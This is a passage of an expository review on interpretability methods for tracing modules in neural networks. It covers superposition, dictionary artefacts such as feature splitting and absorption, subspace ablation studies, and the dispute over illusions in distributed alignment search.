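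These heads are an awkward case for the third premise. A researcher who traces several abilities back through the same broadcast heads will find that the abilities have a common cause, but the heads distribute information, and its use depends on the later circuits that read it. The reverse problem can occur if the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed and studies only one prompt, because the heads may carry a single concept on that prompt and look like part of a specialised circuit for it.

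### Whether separate modules surround the shared space

The design of these experiments follows a theory from neuroscience in which specialised processors work largely on their own and exchange information through a common workspace. Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules, and they point out that a transformer has no obviously separate processors for different inputs. They do not conclude that a model with such a workspace must also have the specialised processors.

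Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, go further in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, writing that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a global workspace "appears with training". The paper they discuss provides much better evidence for the workspace than for the modules. Their commentary is also not fully independent, since they wrote it during several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, and some of the experiments came out of those exchanges.

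Their comparison with the brain nevertheless identifies differences that matter for tracing. The theory predicts workspace neurons with a distinctive anatomy, including long connections across the cortex. Claude has no such dedicated population, because the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry all the other content. Removing a set of units would therefore damage both the J-space and that other content. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that circulate between regions. A transformer instead passes information through its layers once for each token, so broadcasting in the model means that later layers read what earlier ones wrote.

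Gurnee and colleagues also say that they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The task clearly plays a part. For example, numbers for the length of a line appeared in the J-space when the model had to report the length, but not when it only had to continue the text. Until researchers know the mechanism, they cannot tell whether concepts that appear in the J-space together share a specific cause or have only passed through the same general selection process.

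A later experiment suggests that entry may be abrupt. Dehaene and Naccache had objected that the first draft of the paper did not show the all-or-none response that the theory predicts. The researchers then blended the embeddings of two country names in various proportions. In the early layers, the activations reflected these proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two at a threshold.

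Such a switch would make the causes of shared content hard to find with gradients, because gradients are close to zero away from the threshold. A researcher could miss the input that determines what the rest of the model receives, and conclude that features that depend on the same switch have nothing in common.

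## How superposition and distributed coding hide or imitate modules

The second premise of the argument is that researchers trace the units in which the network computes. If a network spreads each function over many neurons, or uses each neuron for many functions, tracing neurons can miss its modules. Tools that undo this mixing can instead break one connected computation into what look like separate parts.

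### Four kinds of mixing

Distributed coding means representing one feature across many neurons. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Conversely, a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience, describes neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. Superposition concerns directions rather than neurons. When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

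Superposition and distributed coding often occur together, but they are different. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two ideas, composition and superposition. In composition, several features together describe one thing, as "red" and "square" describe a red square, and the features' representations don't need to overlap.

Polysemantic neurons do not require overlap either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments by Victor Lecomte and others on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Some neurons still became polysemantic because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for two features, and training did not separate them. But if there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than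 one feature.

Mixed selectivity can serve the opposite purpose to superposition, which fits many features into fewer dimensions. Suppose a red or green light appears on the left or right, and one neuron responds to red and another to left. No weighted sum of their responses can separate "red on the left or green on the right" from the other two cases. Adding a third neuron that responds only to red on the left makes this possible, by representing the two variables in three dimensions. Colour and position both affect the third neuron's response, so a causal trace that finds both is correct.

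### Two modules that no single neuron shows

Suppose a grammar feature has strength $a$, an arithmetic feature has strength $b$, and two neurons carry both:

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b.$$

The grammar feature lies along the direction (1, 1) and the arithmetic feature along (1, −1). Later layers can read them as

$$a = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

If $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 2, four ablations have the following effects.

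| Ablation | Activations | Grammar reading | Arithmetic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 6, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove direction (1, 1) | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove direction (1, −1) | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

Silencing neuron 1 puts both readings off by 3, and silencing neuron 2 puts both off by 1. For any values of $a$ and $b$, the two errors are the same size, half the activation that the researcher removed. A trace of neurons would therefore show complete overlap between grammar and arithmetic, whereas removing one direction at a time gives a perfect double dissociation. The modules exist, but the researcher has to know which directions to test, or learn a rotation of the neurons that recovers those directions.

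Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are perpendicular and the rotation loses no information.

The example works because nothing acts on the neurons one at a time, whereas an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 4, the activations should be 6 and −2, but a function that turns negative numbers into zero would make them 6 and 0, and later layers would read both features as 3. Neurons are therefore more natural units inside an MLP layer than in the residual stream, which applies no such function.

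### Three features in two dimensions

With three features and two dimensions, the directions can no longer all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement places them 120 degrees apart. If each direction $w_i$ has length 1, the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ between any two is −1/2. The activations are $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and reading feature $i$ gives

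$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the three readings are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers the features exactly.

Now suppose a researcher removes direction 1 while only feature 2 is active:

$$h' = h - (w_1 \cdot h)\,w_1 = w_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_1, \qquad w_2 \cdot h' = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

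The reading of feature 2 falls to 75%, and by symmetry the reading of feature 3 does too when it is active alone. No other linear operation can remove feature 1 without changing the other two. The three directions sum to zero, so $w_1 = -(w_2 + w_3)$, and any linear operation that leaves $w_2$ and $w_3$ unchanged also leaves $w_1$ unchanged.

The damage is worse when features 2 and 3 are active together. Their sum is $-w_1$, so removing direction 1 deletes everything, even though feature 1 is inactive. A researcher might conclude that feature 1 helps the network combine the other two. Researchers working with sparse autoencoder features avoid this mistake by subtracting the feature's activation instead of its whole direction. Feature 1's reading is negative here and counts as zero, so they subtract nothing. This method can still remove too little. When features 1 and 2 are both active at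 strength 1, feature 1's reading is only 1/2, and subtracting that amount removes only half of feature 1.

Overlaps in large networks can be much smaller. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps between $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions sum to at least $d(d-m)/m$, counting each pair twice. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this makes the typical overlap at least 0.015. One other active feature then causes little interference, but if 300 others are active at equal strength and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference is about $0.015 \times \sqrt{300}$, or a quarter of a feature's own strength.

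Training can produce overlap because most features are rarely active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass features through a narrow layer and rebuild them. When the features were sparse, the networks kept more features than the layer had dimensions. Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, with two on-off features and one dimension. Each feature is independently active 5% of the time. Storing one and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of 0.05. Storing them in opposite directions, as $f_1 - f_2$, fails only when both are active, so the expected error is $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$.

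Recovering the two features requires a nonlinear step, because the best linear read-out explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. A researcher who relies on a linear read-out could therefore conclude that the network represents the features poorly when it represents them almost perfectly.

### Spurious connections

Overlap also creates connections between unrelated features. Researchers calculate the direct effect of one feature on another, called a virtual weight, by multiplying the matrices between them. If a later layer reads feature 1 in the 120-degree example, feature 2 has a virtual weight of −1/2 on that reading, even if the two are unrelated.

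Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights in small networks, including one with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained that network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary and place low confidence in them.

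*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely.

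A weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. A researcher who counts raw weights between grammar and arithmetic features could therefore find dense connections even if hardly any of them matter. The filtered network is still complex, though, because the number of helpful virtual weights exceeded the model's 2.9 million parameters.

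Attribution graphs reduce the problem by including only features that are active on the prompt. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their group's main motivation for studying such graphs. But interference is a real influence, and an input designed to activate many overlapping features at once can combine effects that are negligible on ordinary inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such inputs as superposition formed. Two groups of features can therefore be almost independent on ordinary text but affect each other on adversarial inputs.

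### How a dictionary can imitate modules

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder to undo superposition, and they call its list of features a dictionary. This training favours sparse explanations, which may not match the network's own units.

One common error is splitting, in which a dictionary uses several features for what the network represents as one. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that a dictionary had split a simple binary property, related to the order of two names in a sentence, across at least ten features, most of which were active on different prompts.

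The pieces of a split feature can easily be mistaken for modules. If a dictionary splits "plural subject" into one feature for recipes and another for news reports, different words will activate each, so tracing will show different causes for the two features. The network may still use a single direction for both.

Absorption makes dependent features look independent. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along a direction $w_1$ and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction $w_2$. The second feature is never active without the first, so an accurate dictionary activates both on "short". Another dictionary can instead activate a single feature with the direction $w_1 + w_2$ on that word and leave its "starts with S" feature inactive. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has less total feature activity, so training favours it.

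The network always represents "starts with S" when it represents "short", but the dictionary's features for the two are never active together. Ablating the dictionary's "starts with S" feature would therefore leave the spelling of "short" intact, as if the model spelled this word by a separate route. David Chanin and others found almost exactly this case in Gemma-2-2B. The feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Ablating a feature specific to "short" lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Average rates of this effect, called absorption, reached about 35% across many dictionaries, although Shi and colleagues note that this figure depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

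Absorption occurs here even though $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular, so it does not require superposition. It can appear wherever one feature implies another, and such hierarchies are common in language.

Dictionaries also divide up continuous quantities. Joshua Engels and others found that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. A dictionary may use separate features for different parts of a curve like this, and damaging one feature would then affect different days than damaging another. This resembles Shallice's two patients, whose blind patches lay in different places on a single visual map.

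Finally, error terms can hide a common cause. They probably contain dense computations that serve many tasks, because sparse training discourages features that are active on most inputs. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, 39% of the influence in the unpruned graphs ran through error terms.

Researchers can check for these errors by repeating the analysis with different dictionary sizes and random starting points. Splitting usually increases with size, so a division that appears only in the largest dictionary is suspect. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, expects methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations to avoid splitting altogether.

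### Storing features and computing with them

Superposition matters more for modules if networks also compute in superposition, using the same neurons for many unrelated operations. This is harder than storing features, which only requires that a later layer can recover them despite interference. To compute, the network must apply a nonlinear function to the mixture and still keep the results separable.

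Micah Adler and Nir Shavit gave a precise version of this difference in 2024, which Shi and colleagues summarise. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store $n$ on-off features in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$. Suppose that a network must instead compute $n$ new features, each of which is active when a particular pair of inputs is active, and deliver them in any order that its weights specify. There are $n!$ possible orders, so the weights must hold about $n \log_2 n$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight,

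$$m^2 \gtrsim n \log_2 n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \gtrsim \sqrt{n \log_2 n}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, a network needs a width of about 20 to store a million features and about 4,500 to compute them. The bound applies to a design that can be set up for any of these orders, so a network that only computes one fixed set of features could be smaller.

A network can compute far more features than it has neurons. In a construction by Kaarel Hänni and others, each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of those inputs are active. A later layer detects whether a particular pair is active by averaging all the neurons that receive both inputs. Each operation is therefore spread over many neurons, which also serve other operations. Tracing neurons would show hundreds of overlapping circuits, although each operation has its own inputs and output.

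Hänni and others also proved that all these pairs can be read from suitable layers with random weights. Being able to read a computed feature from a layer is therefore weak evidence that training put it there, or that the network uses it.

### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions do not show that training leads networks to compute in superposition. In 2025, Dan Braun and others seemed to have a small example of this. Their network has only 50 neurons but receives 100 inputs, few of which are active at a time. It has to output each input unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 0.0833 per input, and the trained network had a lower loss. Braun and others called this compressed computation.

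Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network first places its 100 inputs along random directions that overlap slightly, and a connection around the neurons carries this mixture to the output. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons were in effect learning

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

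where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and the matrix $M$ adds a little of each input to the targets for the others. With $M$ set to zero, the network's advantage over the simple solution disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained the network with $M$ and then continued without it. As they increased $M$ from zero, the advantage first grew and later shrank. Their own hand-built network reproduced this pattern but not the full advantage, so the mechanism is partly unexplained.

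Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the connection that caused the mixing and changed the training objective. The network learned 50 inputs and ignored the other 50 when trained on the usual squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Higher powers give large errors more weight, so spreading the error over all inputs lowers the loss. For example, one error of 1 adds about as much to the loss as two errors of 0.7 when squared (1 against 0.98), but twice as much when raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.48).

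In this network, each input uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one input produced to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the second input's output was then the largest. Ignoring half the inputs would give a loss 28 times as high as the network's.

The second and third papers do not contradict each other, because they describe different networks. Stefan Heimersheim co-authored all three papers. The original network probably does not compute in superposition, but the modified one probably does. The modified network's outputs are too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, but it clearly handles more functions than it has neurons. It is unclear whether large models do the same, since language models are not trained on the fourth power of the error.

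The modified network is a good test case for claims about modules because its 100 functions are independent by design, and each output should depend on only one input. Yet by these averages, silencing the 5 or 6 neurons that serve one input would also take at least one neuron from up to 54 of the other 99 inputs. A researcher looking for modules among the neurons would therefore see a single interconnected system.

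### Evidence for superposition in large models

The evidence for superposition is strongest at a model's output. A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. Yizhou Liu and others used a small model of superposition to predict that loss would fall in inverse proportion to a network's width. In published language models they measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But they treated tokens as the features and did not examine the models' intermediate layers.

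For those middle layers, the evidence is mostly indirect. Templeton and colleagues took superposition as a working hypothesis when they built their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the size of a dictionary cannot confirm it. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and feature splitting could account for many of the remaining 12 million or so. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites other work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which large language models appear to correct errors in specific features, as some theories of computation in superposition require.

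Polysemantic neurons, which superposition was meant to explain, may have other causes, including rotated codes and accidents of training. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Human judgement is also unreliable here. Tolga Bolukbasi and others showed people the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in the language model BERT, and the participants found a pattern 80% of the time. They found one 82% of the time for random directions and 14% of the time for random sets of sentences.

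Superposition is therefore well established in small networks and at the output of language models, and plausible but unmeasured in their inner layers. If grammar and arithmetic share neurons, that is weak evidence about whether they are separate modules, because superposition could produce the same overlap. If they use different neurons, as Han and colleagues found, superposition is a poor explanation, unless the separation comes from counting only the strongest neurons. Separation between dictionary features is weaker evidence of modules than separation between neurons, because training the dictionary can create it.

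## Modules as directions rather than neurons

If superposition can make two separate computations share every neuron, overlapping neurons do not rule out modularity. Saha and colleagues therefore look for modules among subspaces. They train a map that splits a layer's activity into two parts, one for each of two functions, then remove one part and test which function suffers. They found double dissociations between subspaces in networks that earlier researchers had judged non-modular. This evidence is weaker the more flexible the map is, because a flexible enough map can separate functions that the network itself does not separate.

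### Three kinds of map

Let $h$ be the activity of a layer with $D$ neurons. Saha and colleagues multiply it by a $D \times D$ matrix $Q$ and cut the result into three parts:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The part $z_A$ should contain what function A needs, $z_B$ what function B needs, and $z_{\text{res}}$ everything else. They compare three nested kinds of matrix, from the most to the least restricted:

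- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if A and B use different neurons.
- A rotation can use mixtures of neurons, but the directions for A and B have to be perpendicular.
- An invertible linear map can also separate directions that are not perpendicular.

A rotation is enough when two neurons carry $a + b$ and $a - b$. Suppose instead that they carry a grammar feature of strength $a$ and an arithmetic feature of strength $b$ as

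$$n_1 = a + 0.8b, \qquad n_2 = 0.6b.$$

Later layers can still recover both, since $b = n_2/0.6$ and $a = n_1 - \tfrac{4}{3}n_2$. If $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 5, the activations are 8 and 3. The grammar direction is (1, 0) and the arithmetic direction is (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. Rotation keeps the axes perpendicular, so if one axis follows grammar, the other must be (0, 1) rather than the arithmetic direction. Removing (0, 1) leaves activations of 8 and 0, which lowers the arithmetic reading to 0 but also raises the grammar reading from 4 to 8. An invertible map whose axes need not be perpendicular can separate the two, so that removing arithmetic alone leaves activations of 4 and 0, and removing grammar alone leaves 4 and 3.

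Saha and colleagues limit how much such a map may distort the activity, as measured by its condition number $\kappa$, the most that the map stretches any vector divided by the least. A map with condition number $\kappa$ can make two directions perpendicular only if they are at least $2\arctan(1/\kappa)$ apart. A rotation has a $\kappa$ of 1, so the directions must already be 90 degrees apart. The example needs a $\kappa$ of 3. Some of the maps they trained on vision models reached about 10,000, which would be enough to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. Such a map also magnifies tiny differences in activity, so a separation that needs it is much weaker evidence than one that needs only a rotation.

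### What the training rewards

For networks with explicit tasks, the researchers train $Q$ together with two linear read-outs, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A), y^A\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B), y^B\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the matrix within the chosen kind. Each part has to contain enough information for its own task. Nothing in this formula penalises a part for also containing information about the other task, or rewards a map because removing a part does selective damage.

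Pretrained vision and language models have no such pair of tasks, so Saha and colleagues use contrasting examples instead. Each input $x_i$ gets a partner $x^+_{A,i}$ that matches it in property A and differs in property B, and another partner that does the reverse. The loss for A is

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x^+_{A,i}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j \ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x^-_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

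The function "sim" measures the similarity of two vectors, the inputs $x^-_j$ are non-matching examples, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_A$ places inputs that share property A close together in $z_A$. A corresponding loss does the same for B.

### An index of double dissociation

Where they can ablate a subspace and measure performance, Saha and colleagues summarise the result in a double-dissociation index:

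$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the intended drop in accuracy on task $i$, when the ablation targets that task, and $c_i$ is the collateral drop on task $i$, when the ablation targets the other task. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops.

One of their experiments uses a task from a 2013 study by Valerio Mante and others. A recurrent network, which updates the same units at every moment from new input and its own previous state, receives noisy evidence about motion and about colour. A context signal determines which of the two it has to report. Across ten networks of 256 units, accuracy was about 87% on both versions. Ablating the motion subspace reduced it to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour, while ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 84.6% for motion and 55.8% for colour.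 The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is

$$0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278.$$

Guessing gives 50% in this task, so an ablation that only destroys the information can score at most about 0.37. The result is about three quarters of that maximum. It also passes Shallice's test for resource artefacts, because each ablated network outperforms the other on one task.

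Only an invertible linear map achieved this. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero at every subspace size the researchers tried. Ablating the residual part lowered accuracy to about 72% on both versions, so the two subspaces do not account for the whole computation. The network seems to have two separable parts that also depend on something shared.

### A network that had looked non-modular

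The main experiment revisits a 2019 study in which Guangyu Robert Yang and others trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once. To find specialised units, they compared how much each unit's activity varies across trials of two tasks:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) - \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) + \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}.$$

This fractional task variance is 1 for a unit that varies only during task A, −1 for one that varies only during task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues report that Yang's group found clear clusters of units in networks with some activation functions but not in networks with tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

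Saha and colleagues trained new networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and compared two of the tasks: Anti, in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1, in which it must report the stronger of two stimuli. With softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, 74% of the units were specialised for one task (an absolute value above 0.5), compared with 30% with tanh.

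In the softplus network, ablating the units assigned to each task gave an index of 0.59, which rose to 0.73 with rotations and 0.70 with linear maps. In the tanh network, the index was 0.00 for units, 0.08 for a trained permutation, 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for linear maps. Tracing individual neurons would therefore have missed a separation that ablating subspaces reveals.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact values. First, the search does not always find the best map. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, but with softplus the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73. Second, choosing the best of many attempts tends to raise a score. Saha and colleagues save the version of each map that does the most targeted damage during training, and their linear results match the highest values they obtained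 across all subspace sizes and condition numbers.

Results for other task pairs suggest that this selection explains little of the effect. Saha and colleagues also paired DM1 with two variants that need the same comparison, one with a delay between the stimuli and one in which the network has to ignore some of its input. For these pairs, even the best linear maps reached an index of only 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network. The tanh network is thus modular for Anti and DM1, which the researchers chose because they share no computational requirements, but not for tasks that share a step.

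### Vision and language models

The training images for the vision models combined 800 photographs with 800 artistic styles. Saha and colleagues looked up each new image's 99 nearest neighbours in the content subspace and in the style subspace. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, neighbours in the content subspace shared the image's content 5.3 times as often as neighbours in the style subspace did. Neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as those in the content subspace. With permutations, both ratios were close to 1. Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family the ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3, even for linear maps.

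The content subspace also transferred to images that combine one object's outline with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. An image's neighbours in the subspace tended to share its shape. This makes it less likely that the map learned only peculiarities of the training images.

For language, Saha and colleagues separated meaning from grammatical structure. They trained the map on one collection of sentences and used another to test whether the semantic subspace could pick out a paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammar and different words. They also ran the reverse test for syntax. Paraphrases often repeat words, as the researchers acknowledge, so the semantic subspace could partly reflect vocabulary. The syntactic result is more convincing because sentences with the same structure had few words in common.

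The table compares the three kinds of map. For GPT-2 XL, the score is the proportion by which the wrong subspace does worse than the right one at finding the best match, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

| Network | Functions | Test | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softplus | Anti, DM1 | ablation index | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent, tanh | Anti, DM1 | ablation index | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
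| Recurrent, tanh | motion, colour | ablation index | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |
| Swin-Base | content, style | retrieval ratio | 1.0, 1.1 | 2.6, 7.2 | 5.3, 16.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | syntax, semantics | retrieval score | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

Only the recurrent-network results are causal. The paper's abstract states that content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation", but its methods section describes retrieval tests for the models involved, and its discussion proposes behavioural ablations as a next step. A further set of results, also correlational, compares the subspaces with brain scans. Style subspaces better predicted activity in early visual areas, and content subspaces in higher ones. Semantic subspaces better predicted activity in the language areas than syntactic ones did.

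The difference matters because a network can represent something along a direction without depending on that direction. Saha and colleagues used ordinary regression on the motion-and-colour networks to find one direction that predicted the motion evidence and another that predicted the colour evidence. Each accounted for about 77% of the variance, yet ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The vision and language results could have the same weakness, since they show that information about the two properties is separable but not that the models use it separately.

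### How a search can find a path the network does not use

Even a causal test can mislead if the researcher optimises the subspace to pass it. The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023. The researcher first names a variable that the network might compute, such as which of two people a sentence mentions first. The algorithm then looks for a subspace in which swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as if that variable had changed. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, swapping from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

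$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Gradient descent adjusts $v$ until the swaps have the intended effect as often as possible. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this search can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

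$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes these first two units. Running the network on an input of 1, but swapping in the component along this direction from an input of 5, changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The swap uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which affects the output through a path that the network never uses on its own.

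Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-names task, where the answer is the name that appears only once. They applied distributed alignment search to an MLP layer between the earlier heads, which signal where the repeated name stands, and the later heads, which copy the other name. Swapping activity along the direction it found reduced the model's logit preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activity increased that preference by 8%. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity cannot affect the output. After the part of the direction in those dimensions was removed, swapping along the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

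They also repeated the search with random weights in place of the layer's real ones. The direction found this way had an even stronger effect, although random weights cannot contain anything the model has learned. This is a serious problem for claims about modules, because a researcher could find a subspace with a convincing causal effect in almost any MLP layer that lies between two parts of the network that communicate.

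### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these directions are real features of distributed representations, and that activity in a working network will normally vary along some dimensions that don't affect later parts of the network.

Wu and colleagues also object to the test of removing the disconnected part of a direction. In the three-unit network, the genuine direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has a disconnected part. Removing it leaves the shorter vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along that vector without rescaling it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine direction. They add that rescaling the vector to length 1, as Makelov's code does, would make the problem worse, but in this network the swap then gives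 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because the output depends on only one direction and every remainder points along it. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works in a layer with hundreds of output dimensions.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component rarely changes an answer by itself. The average preference for the correct name was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though the answer usually stays the same.

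Both groups nevertheless obtained good results in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% after they removed the part that the later heads cannot read. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which those heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads also write to it. Tracing a subspace's causes and effects in this way gives much better evidence than the success of the swap, which the search was designed to maximise.

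Wu and colleagues found that the attention heads in one layer jointly carry the position of the names, which tracing one head at a time would have missed. When they searched each head's output separately, the score was 0% for every head. It was below 20% for the two most important heads together and about 48% for the combined output of all the heads.

An MLP layer has a parallel route around it, but the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues ablated have none around the subspace, because everything they remember has to pass through their 256 units. Setting a subspace to zero can still put the network into an unusual state, though. In the earlier example with directions 37 degrees apart, the map reads grammar from both neurons and removes it by changing only the first. If a map distorts badly, a small reading could cause a large, disruptive change. Saha and colleagues could test for this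 by swapping the activity in the motion subspace between trials. If the subspace carries the motion evidence, the network's output should match the other trial's motion rather than be random.

### Maps without limits

The problem gets worse if the map between the network and the algorithm does not have to be linear. Distributed alignment search is based on causal abstraction, a theory in which a network implements an algorithm if changing parts of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can take any form, any network matches any algorithm. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations in each layer.

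If every sentence produces its own pattern of activity, a flexible enough map can identify the sentence from the pattern and rearrange the patterns so that one coordinate holds a grammatical variable and another an arithmetical one. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, which suggests why a map of unlimited flexibility is uninformative.

Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the two-names task with language models whose weights were still random. They also found a successful match for the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training. But as training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient. Researchers may therefore learn more about a network from how complex the map needs to be than from how accurate it is.

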